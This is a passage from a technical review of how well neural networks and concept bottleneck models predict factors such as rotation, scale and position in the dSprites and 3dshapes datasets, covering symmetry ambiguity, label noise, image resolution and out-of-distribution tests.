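Whether a real network can measure tilt that finely depends on the pixels. The corners of a square 20 pixels wide are about 14 pixels from its centre, so turning it by 2.3 degrees moves each corner by a little over half a pixel. At half the size, the corners move by less than a third of a pixel. Every pixel in dSprites is either black or white, so such a small movement changes the image only where it flips a pixel along the edge. The difference is easier to detect for large ellipses than for small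 squares. The true ceiling on accuracy must lie between 58% and 97.5%, but symmetry alone can't determine where.

This could explain the surprisingly high accuracy on two-valued rotation in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. The first and last rotations fall in different halves of the turn, so a model that distinguished all the other angles would be right 97.5% of the time. If it were also perfect on the other four concepts, its average accuracy would be 99.5%, close to the 99.3% the paper reports. The agreement is only suggestive, because those models used a subset of the images.

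If that explanation is right, the high score is of little practical use, because a network that separates 0 from 184.6 degrees by a few pixels on the edge of an ellipse has learned a quirk of the dataset's numbering. Evenly spaced angles with no repeated end would remove the quirk. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) generates its own version of dSprites this way, with 16 rotations that stop short of a full turn. Each step is 22.5 degrees, so a quarter turn is exactly four steps, and rotations that should look alike produce the same image. The paper also rotates each shape at a higher resolution before shrinking it, which smooths the jagged edges. On those images, the accuracy ceilings of 25%, 50% and 100% should hold almost exactly.

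### An experiment with unambiguous rotations

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that ambiguity limits the scores. It compared 17 methods for predicting the five varying factors of dSprites from the image. Thirteen were networks trained only on labelled images. The other four first learned an internal description of the images without complete labels, and then a small additional network learned to predict the factor values from that description. Every factor, including shape, was represented as a number, and the first thirteen networks were trained to minimise squared error.

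Most methods had an R² between about 70% and 95% on test images chosen at random from the same dataset. Schott and colleagues suspected that the symmetries were lowering the scores, so they removed all rotations of 90 degrees or more and retrained every model. Most scores rose to nearly 100%. The table shows some of the results, each a single R² for all five factors together.

| Network | All rotations | Rotations below 90 degrees |
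|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 81.1% | 98.1% |
| Standard convolutional network | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| Convolutional network given pixel coordinates | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-101, a deeper one, pretrained on photographs | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| Rotation-equivariant network | 53.6% | 53.0% |

Twelve of the 17 methods reached at least 98% on the restricted images. The rotation-equivariant network's score hardly changed, even though its design makes its internal values change in step with any rotation of the image. Schott and colleagues traced the network's errors to the horizontal and vertical positions, which it predicted badly whether or not the rotations were ambiguous.

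They concluded that the ambiguity explained the lower scores on the full dataset. That is mostly convincing, but restricting the angles also removed the repeated orientation at the end of the range and the sudden drop in the label from 360 to 0 degrees. That drop makes a heart's angle harder to predict as a plain number, even though a heart has no rotational symmetry. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of symmetry. The distinction matters less for practical questions, such as whether these networks can measure a shape's tilt, because the scores near 100% show that they can.

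The scores on the full dataset also suggest that some networks detected the small differences in tilt. The calculations below assume that the reported score is a plain average of the five factors. If the look-alikes were identical, a network that was perfect on the other four factors could score at most 88.8% overall. Seven of the 17 methods scored higher. The pretrained ResNet-101 scored 95.7%, which requires an R² of at least 78% on rotation, compared with the symmetry ceiling of 44%. The standard convolutional network stayed below the ceiling. No method exceeded 97.1%, the limit that the repeated end would impose on a network that resolved everything else.

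None of these were concept bottleneck models, since they predicted only the factors and had no label predictor. The finding applies to concept bottleneck models too because the limit comes from the images and labels, which a concept predictor also uses. In independent and sequential training, the concept predictor learns from the concept loss alone, so it is the same kind of network that Schott and colleagues tested. In joint training, the loss on the final answer might influence which of several equivalent angles the model predicts, but two identical images still produce identical concept values. The percentages aren't comparable, since most concept bottleneck models treat rotation as a choice among separate values and report accuracy instead of R².

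### Viewing angle in 3dshapes

The "orientation" factor in 3dshapes causes none of these problems, though it sounds like the same concept. *Supplementary Material for Lost in Latent Space* explains that orientation in dSprites is the rotation of the shape about its centre. In 3dshapes it is the angle from which the camera views the scene, and the objects don't rotate.

The symmetry of the object doesn't matter in 3dshapes. An upright pill, one of the four shapes, looks the same from every side, but the walls and floor behind it shift as the camera moves, and this shows the angle. The 15 angles that Burgess and Kim used also span only 60 degrees, in steps of 4.3 degrees. Even a cube in an empty scene would look different at each of them, and the label never jumps from its highest value back to its lowest.

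Schott and colleagues ran the same 17 methods on 3dshapes without removing any angles. On randomly chosen test images, twelve of them had an R² of 100.0%, and the lowest had 97.1%. If the score is again a plain average, now of six factors, those twelve had an R² of at least 99.7% on viewing angle. Their typical error was then at most about one degree, a quarter of the gap between neighbouring angles, so they could nearly always have identified the right one of the fifteen angles.

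## How can a rotation concept be made learnable?

Each image in 3dshapes matches only one viewing angle. The simplest way to make rotation in dSprites equally unambiguous is to keep only the images rotated by less than 90 degrees. Within that range, no two rotations produce the same picture of any shape.

*DSReg* restricts the rotations in this way. It trains an encoder, a network that converts each image into a short list of numbers, on pairs of similar images without labels. A second step recombines the numbers so that each one tracks a single factor. Even with the restriction, the best linear function of the encoder's numbers predicted the five factors together with an R² of only about 0.53. The second step can't add information, so it could do no better. Most of the networks that Schott and colleagues trained for the same range of rotations scored nearly 100%, so the images themselves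 don't impose this limit. Removing the ambiguity makes rotation learnable, but a particular training method may still fail.

The restriction discards three quarters of the images, including every upside-down heart, although the rotation of a heart was never ambiguous. It also leaves a jump in the labels for squares. The last recorded rotation below 90 degrees is 83.1, and a square at that angle looks like a square at 0 degrees turned by only 6.9 degrees, yet the two labels are at opposite ends of the range.

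Each shape could instead have its own range, with a quarter turn for squares, a half turn for ellipses and a full turn for hearts. Rotation would then be correlated with shape, since any label above 180 degrees would belong to a heart, and this is a drawback for measuring concepts separately. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* uses different ranges on purpose, and keeps all its hearts upright to check that its model can learn that they never rotate.

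### Scoring rotation up to symmetry

Another remedy keeps every image and changes which predictions count as correct. For a shape with rotational symmetry of order $s$, two rotations are equivalent if they differ by a multiple of $360/s$ degrees. If a square has the label 100 degrees, the equivalent rotations are 10, 100, 190 and 280. A prediction of 10 fits the picture perfectly, so its error should be zero. The error is the distance from the prediction $\hat\theta$ to the nearest rotation equivalent to the label $\theta$:

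$$d_s(\theta, \hat\theta) = \min_{k} \left| \theta - \hat\theta - \frac{360k}{s} \right|,$$

where $k$ runs over the whole numbers. A prediction of 30 degrees for the same square would have an error of 20.

| Shape | Error if the label is 100° and the prediction 10° | Largest possible error | Average error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0° | 45° | 22.5° |
| Ellipse | 90° | 90° | 45° |
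| Heart | 90° | 180° | 90° |

An average error of 20 degrees is good for hearts but barely better than guessing for squares, so researchers should report the shapes separately or divide each error by its largest possible value. If they report accuracy instead, they need to allow a tolerance of at least half a step, about 4.6 degrees, because neither a quarter turn nor a half turn is a whole number of steps in dSprites, and so few of the recorded angles are exactly equivalent.

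The same rule can serve as a training loss. If the loss measures only the distance to the nearest equivalent angle, the output needs to be close to just one of those angles and is no longer pulled towards their average.

Scarvelis and colleagues use this idea for three-dimensional objects. Their method doesn't require each object's symmetry as an input. It treats all 24 rotations that leave a cube unchanged as equivalent, because these include the symmetries of many real objects. The first network predicts the object's orientation only up to one of these rotations, so undoing the predicted rotation may leave a bench upside down or on its side. A second network, the "flipper", then predicts which of the 24 rotations would put the object in its standard pose. If the object is symmetric, several of the 24 are correct.

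On ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models, the method found the upward direction to within 10 degrees for 89.2% of objects, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier method. When it failed, it was usually off by about 90 or 180 degrees, which means the flipper's choice was wrong.

The method would be simpler on dSprites, where all three shapes have only rotational symmetries that are multiples of 90 degrees. One network could predict the angle modulo 90 degrees, and another could choose whether to add 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. All four choices would be right for a square, two for an ellipse and one for a heart. The first network wouldn't need information about the shape, but a wrong choice by the second would introduce an error of at least 90 degrees for a heart.

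Comparing images instead of angles avoids having to list the symmetries, because a predicted rotation counts as correct if it produces the right image. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* tests this on rotated handwritten digits. Training on differences between images gave a mean squared image error of 0.24, compared with 0.36 for training on differences between angles. Training on images gave a higher angle error (0.97 compared with 0.47), but that measure also penalises differences that don't change the image. The approach requires a way to redraw the image for any value of the concept, which is easy for rotation but much harder for most concepts in photographs.

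### Encoding the angle as a point on a circle

The usual way to make rotations of 359 and 1 degrees neighbours is to replace the angle $\theta$ with the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, a point on a circle of radius 1. The two rotations become (0.9998, −0.0175) and (0.9998, 0.0175), which are close together. The standard function atan2 converts a point back into an angle.

*RingNav* (2026) stores a heading, the direction something faces, as a cosine and a sine. After each update, it divides the pair by its length to keep the point on the unit circle. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also encodes dSprites rotations with a cosine and a sine, but it computes them from the true labels, so it never has to recover an ambiguous angle from an image.

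The pair removes the jump at 360 degrees but not the ambiguity, because an ellipse's two possible angles are still opposite points on the circle. Multiplying the angle by the order of symmetry before encoding it solves this problem:

$$u_s(\theta) = (\cos s\theta, \; \sin s\theta).$$

Adding $360/s$ degrees to $\theta$ adds a full turn to $s\theta$, so all equivalent rotations map to the same point. For a square at 10, 100, 190 or 280 degrees, $4\theta$ is 40, 400, 760 or 1,120 degrees. These angles differ only by full turns, so the point is always (0.77, 0.64). Converting the point back to an angle and dividing by 4 recovers the tilt.

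This encoding also works when equivalent angles match only approximately, as in dSprites. A square at 92.3 degrees looks almost the same as one at 0, and its point is only 9.2 degrees further around the circle. Small differences in the picture therefore produce small differences in the target.

However, $s$ depends on the shape. Using $s = 4$ for every shape would give an upright heart and an upside-down heart the same point. A concept predictor could output three pairs, one for each shape, with training applied only to the pair for the true shape. In use, the model would have to choose a pair based on its own shape prediction, so mistaking a heart for a square would also make the rotation wrong. People can't easily read a pair such as (0.77, 0.64), so the model should display the angle and convert any correction back into a pair.

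### Building rotation into the network

Nasiri and Bepler built rotation into the structure of TARGET-VAE, a network that learns without labels by compressing images and redrawing them. The encoder applies each of its filters, which are small pattern detectors, at 4, 8 or 16 evenly spaced angles and at every position in the image. It assigns a probability to each combination of angle and position, then refines the angle. The network redraws the object by rotating and shifting the grid of pixel coordinates, so the numbers that describe the object's appearance don't have to store its rotation or position.

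On dSprites, Nasiri and Bepler used eight filter angles and two numbers for appearance, which captured shape and scale. The estimated rotations followed the true ones up to symmetry, though the paper gave no score for them. On handwritten digits turned by random angles, the correlation between estimated and true rotations was 0.80 with four filter angles and 0.93 with sixteen. It fell to 0.005 when Nasiri and Bepler kept four rotated filters but removed the step that chooses among the angles, so rotating the filters wasn't enough by itself.

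Even a network like this can't determine which of a square's four rotations was recorded. Rotating the image by a quarter turn should shift the encoder's probabilities by a quarter turn too. But a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its probabilities must also stay the same. The best the encoder can do is give all four angles the same probability.

TARGET-VAE's zero angle is also arbitrary, so the model won't necessarily assign 0 degrees to an upright heart. To measure its errors on digits, Nasiri and Bepler therefore subtracted the angle it predicted for the unrotated image. In a concept bottleneck model, the rotation labels would set the zero angle.

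Schott and colleagues suspected that their rotation-equivariant network predicted position poorly because convolution, which slides filters across an image, conveys position poorly. That can't be the whole explanation, because their standard convolutional network scored 100% on the restricted images. Building rotation into a network also doesn't always harm its position estimates. TARGET-VAE's position estimates for digits had correlations of about 0.97 with the true values. This may be because TARGET-VAE has an explicit map of positions, but the two experiments also used different images and training methods.

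### Reporting several possible angles

A model can also keep the original rotation labels and report its uncertainty. With a softmax output, this takes no new training, because a well-trained model already divides its probability among the equivalent angles. For an ellipse, it only has to display "30 or 210 degrees" instead of the single most probable angle, and pass all the probabilities to the label predictor.

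Probabilistic concept bottleneck models represent each concept with a probability distribution. A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent an ellipse's two possible angles. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* avoids this problem by using distributions that can have several peaks. On handwritten digits, its model learned a nearly flat distribution for a round 0 and two peaks for a 1. For one 9 that didn't look much like an upside-down 6, the second peak was much smaller. Flexible distributions can therefore represent approximate symmetry, unlike a fixed list of equivalent angles.

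Conformal prediction turns probabilities into a short list of candidates. It adds values to the list, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold. Researchers set the threshold using labelled examples held out of training, so that the lists contain the recorded value at a chosen rate. Scarvelis and colleagues applied this method to their flipper. Half of the lists had at most two of the 24 possible rotations, and 90% had at most eight. When they counted only the best candidate on each list, the average distance between the restored object and its correct pose fell to a quarter of its previous value. A longer list can only improve that figure, so they also published the lengths.

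If the equivalent rotations in dSprites looked exactly alike, an ideal model would list one angle for a heart, two for an ellipse and four for a square. However, the conformal guarantee applies to the average over all images, so a model could meet a 90% target by listing the recorded angle for every heart and ellipse but for only 70% of squares.

Scarvelis and colleagues intend for a person to pick the right pose from each list. This works for a chair that is nearly symmetric but has an obvious front, but not for a dSprites square, because the person has only the same picture as the model and no better way to choose.

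### Does a new definition make the test too easy?

Critics could say that researchers who redefine rotation are raising their scores by making the benchmark easier. This is partly fair when researchers restrict the range, because doing so removes legitimate cases such as upside-down hearts. Restricting the range also makes networks hard to compare if most of them score nearly 100%. However, the networks that Schott and colleagues tested still did much worse on test images with unfamiliar factor values or combinations, so the restriction didn't make every test easy.

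The criticism is much weaker against scoring up to symmetry. A model still has to measure the tilt of every square and the full rotation of every heart, but it no longer loses points for failing to guess which of four identical-looking rotations was used to draw a square. If the image doesn't determine a label, the score on that label can't distinguish accurate measurement from lucky guessing.

Keeping the original dSprites labels can even reward a network for the wrong skill, detecting tiny differences in tilt that exist only because a quarter or half turn isn't a whole number of steps. Similarly, *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026), which compares five methods designed for circular angles on sixteen network architectures, finds that conventionally trained networks rely partly on traces that rotating a photograph leaves in its pixels. Mild JPEG compression, which suppresses those traces,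 reduced their accuracy to between 40% and 89%.

The right definition also depends on how the angle will be used. A robot gripping a plain square block needs only the block's tilt within a quarter turn, which the symmetric definition provides. If the task depends on which side of the block was originally at the front, redefining the concept won't help, and the block must be marked.

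## What else makes one concept harder than another?

A model can predict a concept badly even when the image determines its value, as it does for an object's position in dSprites. Accuracy also depends on how many labels the model learns from, how reliable those labels are, how much the concept changes the pixels, whether the final task requires the concept, and how detailed the image is.

### Too few labels, or wrong ones

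In 2021, Kazhdan and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on smaller versions of dSprites (36,864 images) and 3dshapes (14,000 images), and varied the share of images that had concept labels. Average concept accuracy passed 60% only when almost 40% of the training images had labels. That is well above the average for random guessing, which would be 15% on this version of dSprites and 21% on this version of 3dshapes, but it is still too low for most uses.

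Here, 40% means at most about 14,700 labelled images of dSprites or 5,600 of 3dshapes. On the full dSprites it would mean 295,000 images, and there is no reason to think a model would need that many. Even 14,700 is a lot for such a modest result, since it includes about 900 examples of each of the 16 horizontal positions. The particular networks and training settings probably contributed to the low accuracy. The 60% accuracy may also be spread unevenly across concepts. If shape and scale were perfect, the other three dSprites concepts would need to average only 33%.

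*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* had better results with fewer images. It introduced ConceptShapes, a set of synthetic images that each contain two simple shapes, with up to nine yes-or-no concepts such as the shapes' colour or outline. With 250 images per class, and at most 21 classes, the models learned the concepts well. On the bird photographs of CUB, however, the same kinds of model got at least 15 of the 112 concepts wrong on about half of the images. The paper attributes these errors to ambiguous labels, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Koh and colleagues trained on the same labels averaged only three or four mistakes per photograph. One difference is that Koh and colleagues trained the whole network on the birds, while the later paper left the pretrained part of its network unchanged.

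Semi-supervised methods need fewer labels because they also learn from unlabelled images. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a concept accuracy of 89% on CUB with only one labelled photograph per species. This isn't comparable to results from labelling 40% of dSprites, because all photographs of a species share the same labels in the usual version of CUB, so labelling one is enough to label the rest. Labelling one heart in dSprites doesn't help determine the position of another.

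Medical images are a harder test. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) tested the same semi-supervised method on three medical datasets, with labels for 10% of the images. Concept accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points lower than for a different model trained on all the labels. AUC (0.5 for guessing) shows a larger loss on the BrEaST dataset, from 0.72 to 0.62, but results there varied a lot, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

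Wrong labels can do more damage than missing ones. dSprites and 3dshapes have no wrong labels, so the evidence comes from photographs. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped a random share of the concept labels in CUB before training. With 40% of the labels flipped, average concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%. About 23% of the concepts accounted for almost all of the drop, as this table shows.

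| Labels flipped | All concepts | Most affected concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.6% | 66.5% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 39.6% | 98.6% |

Park and colleagues suggest that the affected concepts are more ambiguous. But ambiguity can't easily explain an accuracy of 39.6% on yes-or-no concepts, because random guessing would average 50%. Another possibility is that a model trained on unreliable labels defaults to predicting "no", which is wrong only for the few attributes that a bird has.

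### How much a concept changes the pixels

Kazhdan and colleagues call a concept "loud" if different values of it produce very different pixels, and "quiet" if they don't. In dSprites, loudness is easy to estimate by counting the pixels that switch between black and white. The table gives these counts for a large and a small square, assuming they are 20 and 10 pixels wide and that one step in position is one pixel.

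| Change | Pixels changed, large square | Pixels changed, small square |
|---|---|---|
| Position, one step | 40 | 20 |
| Position, ten steps | 400 | 200 |
| Scale, one step | 76 | 44 |
| Rotation, one step | 55 | 14 |

Moving the large square by one pixel uncovers a column of 20 pixels on one side and covers another 20 on the other side, for a total of 40. For rotation, two squares of side $a$ with the same centre, one turned by an angle $\theta$, overlap in an octagon of area

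$$\frac{2a^2}{1 + \sin\theta + \cos\theta}.$$

A step of 9.23 degrees leaves an overlap of about 93%. The remaining 7% of each square changes colour, which comes to 55 pixels.

The number of pixels a concept changes matters most for autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and redraw it from them. Training penalises differences between the original and redrawn pixels. Drawing a large square ten pixels too far to the left gets 400 pixels wrong, but drawing it one rotation step off gets only 55 wrong. Training therefore tends to improve position first and rotation later, if at all.

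Kazhdan and colleagues tested how accuracy changes when one concept has a larger effect on the image, using two versions of dSprites. Both had four horizontal and four vertical positions, but one used neighbouring positions and the other used every tenth. The concepts and the number of values were the same, so the versions differed only in how much a change in position altered the image. They trained a weakly supervised autoencoder, which learns from pairs of images that differ in only a few concepts, then trained decision trees to predict the concepts from its compressed representation of each image. The autoencoder's accuracy on shape, scale and rotation was much lower when the positions were far apart, while concept bottleneck models were much less affected.

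The size of a colour difference can matter too. In another experiment, Kazhdan and colleagues gave each dSprites shape one of two colours. The first was always green, and the second was purple, blue or turquoise. If each colour is a point whose coordinates are its amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 1, then purple is 1.73 from green, blue is 1.41 and turquoise is 0.85. Accuracy on colour depended heavily on the pair. They warn that this could make a model unfair, presumably because it might miss differences between people that change few pixels or change them only slightly.

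Concept bottleneck models resist this effect because their training penalises errors in predicted concepts rather than in pixels. With a softmax output, a model that assigns equal probability to all $v$ values of a concept has a loss of $\log v$ on that concept, however many pixels it changes. This loss is 1.1 for the three shapes and 3.7 for the forty rotations. A concept that changes few pixels can still be harder to learn, since the network has to detect a smaller difference in the image.

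The number of pixels each concept changes could also explain why the unsupervised network in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* tracked scale but not rotation. Going from the smallest square to the largest changes 300 pixels, while rotating the largest square changes at most about 137.

### Whether the task needs the concept

Naming an object's shape doesn't require information about its position. If a network is trained only on shape, its layers can map all hearts to similar internal values regardless of position, and may lose that information.

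In 2020, Kazhdan and colleagues looked for this effect in two ordinary classifiers trained on the thinned dSprites. One predicted the shape and the other predicted the combination of shape and scale, both with 100% test accuracy. They then used CME to try to recover all five concepts from the networks' internal values, with concept labels for only 100 images. CME trains a separate classifier for each concept on every layer, then keeps the best layer for each concept. It also uses unlabelled images, by spreading each known label to images with similar internal values.

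CME predicted the relevant concepts, shape and scale, accurately and the irrelevant ones poorly. The paper gives accuracies for individual concepts only in a chart, but a simple model using only CME's predictions picked the correct combination of shape and scale from 18 possibilities for 99.3% of images. That would hardly be possible unless CME almost always predicted both concepts correctly.

These concepts differ in how many labelled examples each value has, as well as in relevance. A hundred labelled images contain about 33 examples of each shape but only about six of each horizontal position, so position would be harder to learn regardless of relevance. Scale is a fairer test of relevance because it had six values and 100 labels in both experiments. CME recovered scale from the network whose task depended on it but not from the network trained only to classify shapes, which is good evidence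 that relevance itself matters.

A concept can score poorly even when the network has the information needed to predict it. Kazhdan and colleagues used an older method for comparison, Net2Vec, which averages the responses of a single layer over the whole image. A model that used Net2Vec's predictions named the shape correctly only 24.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The network itself was always right, so it had the information and Net2Vec failed to extract it.

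In 2021, Kazhdan and colleagues varied the concepts' relevance more gradually, by training networks on their three dSprites tasks. The first task depends on the exact shape, the second only on whether the shape is a heart, and the third only loosely on shape and scale. With 500 labelled images, CME's accuracy on the concepts fell as the task depended less on their exact values. In the second task, for example, a network only has to detect hearts, so it can treat squares and ellipses alike. If it kept no information to tell them apart, the best possible accuracy on shape would be 67%, from getting every heart right and guessing between the other two shapes.

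High accuracy on the final task is therefore a poor guide to whether a network's internal values contain the concepts. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) took image networks that others had already trained and added linear classifiers for 16 yes-or-no concepts in synthetic images, using 500 images with each concept and 500 without it. Two versions of a network called ConvNeXt V2 both named the image's class with an accuracy above 94%, but they differed widely on the concepts. The version that had been trained further on labelled images had a mean concept accuracy of 93.3%. The version that had only learned to fill in hidden parts of images averaged 56.9%, when guessing would give 50%. An older network, ResNet-50, had a concept accuracy of 79.9% but got the class right only 39% of the time, when guessing among the three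 classes would give 33%. Mirhaji and colleagues caution that the networks differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the earlier training.

Training a network directly on concept labels weakens the effect of relevance. In independent and sequential training, the task has no influence on the concept predictor. In joint training, the total loss on an image changes with the predicted value of concept $j$ at the rate

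$$\lambda \frac{\partial L_C}{\partial \hat{c}_j} + \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat{c}_j}.$$

The larger this rate is, the more strongly training adjusts the prediction. If the task doesn't depend on the concept, a good label predictor doesn't use it, so the second term is close to zero. The first term still pushes the prediction towards the true value, but the strength of this push is proportional to $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.01$ it is a hundredth of what it would be at $\lambda = 1$. A concept that the task depends on still gets a push from the second term.

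A small $\lambda$ could therefore bring back the problem that CME revealed in ordinary classifiers. Training is finite and all the concepts share most of the network's layers, so the model could improve on the task at the expense of irrelevant concepts, whose losses have little weight. With a large enough network and unlimited training, it would still learn these concepts, because doing so lowers the total loss. None of these studies tests this prediction on dSprites, but it would be easy to test by training joint models on the shape task with several values of $\lambda$ and comparing their accuracy on position.

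### How many values the pixels can separate

The images in dSprites are 64 pixels wide, which limits how finely a concept can vary before neighbouring values look the same. Rotating a shape by $\Delta$ radians moves a point at distance $r$ from its centre by about $r\Delta$ pixels. One step of rotation, 0.161 radians, therefore moves the corners of the large square ($r = 14.1$ pixels) by 2.3 pixels and those of the small square by 1.1.

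As a rough rule, suppose two values are easy to tell apart if some edge or corner moves by at least one pixel. A full turn then has about $2\pi r$ distinguishable angles, where $r$ is the distance in pixels from the square's centre to a corner. This gives 89 angles for the large square and 44 for the small one, counting angles that look the same because of symmetry. dSprites has 40 rotations, which is just within the limit for the small square.

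Scale and position are also close to their limits. The six scales correspond to widths of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 pixels, so each step moves every edge by one pixel. With seven or more evenly spaced sizes over the same range, each step would move the edges by less than a pixel. For position, the largest square measures 28 pixels from corner to corner. Its centre can move 36 pixels without the square leaving the frame, which allows 37 positions one pixel apart, and dSprites uses 32. These sizes are assumptions, but the result agrees with the dataset's documentation, where Matthey and colleagues say they chose the smallest steps that still changed the pixels.

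Shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels would halve all these movements. One step of scale would move each edge by half a pixel, and one step of rotation would move the small square's corners by 0.6 pixels. Many neighbouring values would produce images that differ in a few pixels at most, and some might produce the same image. Shrinking would hardly affect hue in 3dshapes, because the floor, wall and object each cover many pixels, and any one of them shows the colour.

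Using fewer values has the opposite effect. In the version of dSprites with eight rotations, neighbouring angles are 46 degrees apart, and even the small square's corners move by more than five pixels. Resolution therefore can't explain why the models in the 2021 study needed so many labels.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect of resolution directly with their Sudoku generator, which can draw the same boards at different sizes. They compared cells 50 pixels wide with cells 10 pixels wide. One network read the digits, and the concept detectors used them to predict whether each row, column and block was correct.

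| Measure | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Digits read correctly | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Concept accuracy | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with at least one wrong concept | 25% | 59% |

The lower resolution reduced digit accuracy by less than one percentage point but concept accuracy by five. Each digit belongs to a row, a column and a block, so misreading it can make three concepts wrong. A board also has 81 digits, so at the lower resolution the average board has about 0.9 misread digits and two wrong concepts.

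The mistakes are concentrated on some of the boards. If each of the 27 concepts were wrong independently, 50% of the boards would have at least one wrong concept at the higher resolution and 89% at the lower one, far more than the measured shares. A single misread digit that causes several mistakes at once would produce this clustering.

Low resolution can also make some concepts in an image much harder to detect than others. In the same paper's robot pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, the detectors do no better than chance at detecting whether a robot has knees. Knees are small enough to disappear at that size, while the shape of the head or body remains visible.

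## Do accurate concept predictions hold on unfamiliar images?

Researchers usually draw training and test images at random from the same dataset, and nearly all the accuracies so far were measured this way. A model that scores 99% on such a test may still misjudge a heart that is larger than any in its training data. Images with factor values, or combinations of values, that were absent from training are called out-of-distribution.

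Schott and colleagues built out-of-distribution tests for dSprites, 3dshapes and two other datasets by splitting each one into training and test images in four ways. The table shows these splits for dSprites.

| Test | Training images | Example of a test image |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random sample | Any other image |
| New combinations | Only images with one of the first four rotations, first three horizontal positions or first three vertical positions | A heart in the centre, turned by 90 degrees |
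| Values in between | No images with the second or fifth scale, every fifth rotation, or seven scattered positions in each direction | A heart of the second scale |
| Values beyond the range | No images with the two largest scales, the last eight rotations or the last seven positions in each direction | A heart of the largest scale |

In the test of new combinations, every individual value appears somewhere in training, but training shapes turned by 30 degrees or more are always near one of two edges, never in the centre. The model has to recognise position and rotation independently of each other to get the test images right.

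The training set is 26% of dSprites for the test on new combinations and 33% for the other three tests. (A table in the paper has the training and test shares swapped.) Shape is never held out, because its values have no natural order.

### Results of the four tests

Schott and colleagues trained over 2,000 models, using the same 17 methods as in their experiment on ambiguous rotations. The table gives the median R² across these methods on each test, calculated from the published scores. For dSprites, the middle column is fairer because ambiguous rotations lower all the scores in the first column.

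| Test | dSprites, all rotations | dSprites, rotations below 90 degrees | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| New combinations | 33.0% | 53.3% | 99.8% |
| Values in between | 81.7% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| Values beyond the range | 56.9% | 68.6% | 46.2% |

Schott and colleagues correctly concluded that no method coped with all the tests, whatever its design or training, but the tests differ a lot in difficulty. Networks have little trouble with values between those seen in training, once the rotations are unambiguous. New combinations of values are very hard for most networks on dSprites, but not all. With rotations below 90 degrees, a convolutional network that received pixel coordinates as an extra input scored 99.1%, while a fully connected network scored −8.8%, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

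Networks handle new combinations easily on 3dshapes. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, walls and object are always in roughly the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In dSprites, the network has to find the shape before it can measure anything else.

Values beyond the training range cause large errors on both datasets. The 46.2% for 3dshapes understates the problem, because most values in the test images are familiar. For example, any one hue is beyond the training range in only 29% of them. A model that predicted all familiar values perfectly would have an average R² over the six factors of 92% if it output the highest familiar value whenever the true value was higher, and 23% if it output the training mean instead. The median method's average is closer to 23%.

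Hue may partly explain this. Hue is circular, so the missing hues lie between the last familiar one and the first, and the image doesn't determine whether they should have high numbers or low ones. But predictions of other concepts are also pulled towards the mean. Schott and colleagues divided each prediction's distance from the training mean by the true value's distance from it. In dSprites, the training positions run from 0 to 24, with a mean of 12. If an object is at position 30 and the model predicts 20, the ratio is 8/18, or 0.44. On every dataset, most ratios were between 0 and 1, so the models usually predicted values too close to the mean.

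Different networks also made similar mistakes. On dSprites and 3dshapes, their predictions for values beyond the training range correlated with one another at 0.57 or higher, but correlated negatively with the true values. Training several models and checking whether they agree is therefore a poor way to detect these errors.

When only one factor was unfamiliar, the networks still predicted the familiar factors about as well as on random test images, though their accuracy varied more between models. For example, if a heart is larger than any in training, a model will probably underestimate its size but still get its position right. The label predictor in a concept bottleneck model can then still give the right answer if the label depends only on position, but probably not if it depends on size.

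These networks predicted every factor as a number. A concept bottleneck model that uses a softmax output to choose among separate values has even more trouble with values missing from training. If the second scale, 0.6, never appears in training, the loss lowers its probability on every training image, so the model learns never to predict it. A numerical output can at least return 0.6 after training on 0.5 and 0.7.

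### More images or more combinations?

Larger and newer networks haven't solved the problem. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models to classify each attribute of the images in six datasets, including dSprites and 3dshapes. A prediction counted as correct only if every attribute was right. Almost all the models were perfect on familiar combinations of attribute values, but none handled values missing from training.

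Camposampiero and colleagues also graded new combinations by how much each test image has in common with the closest training image. On dSprites and 3dshapes, most models scored close to 100% if at least two of the image's attribute values had appeared together in training. They did poorly if only one was guaranteed to match. The combinations that Schott and colleagues tested are the easiest kind by this measure, so the low scores on dSprites are surprising. A likely reason is that their training images covered only a small part of the dataset, with most shapes either near an edge or almost unrotated.

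Using a separate network for each attribute improved accuracy on the hardest combinations by an average of 21 percentage points over the best ordinary design, but it makes the model several times larger. Separating only the first layer improved accuracy by 23 points over a standard network, ResNet-18, with at most 16% more parameters.

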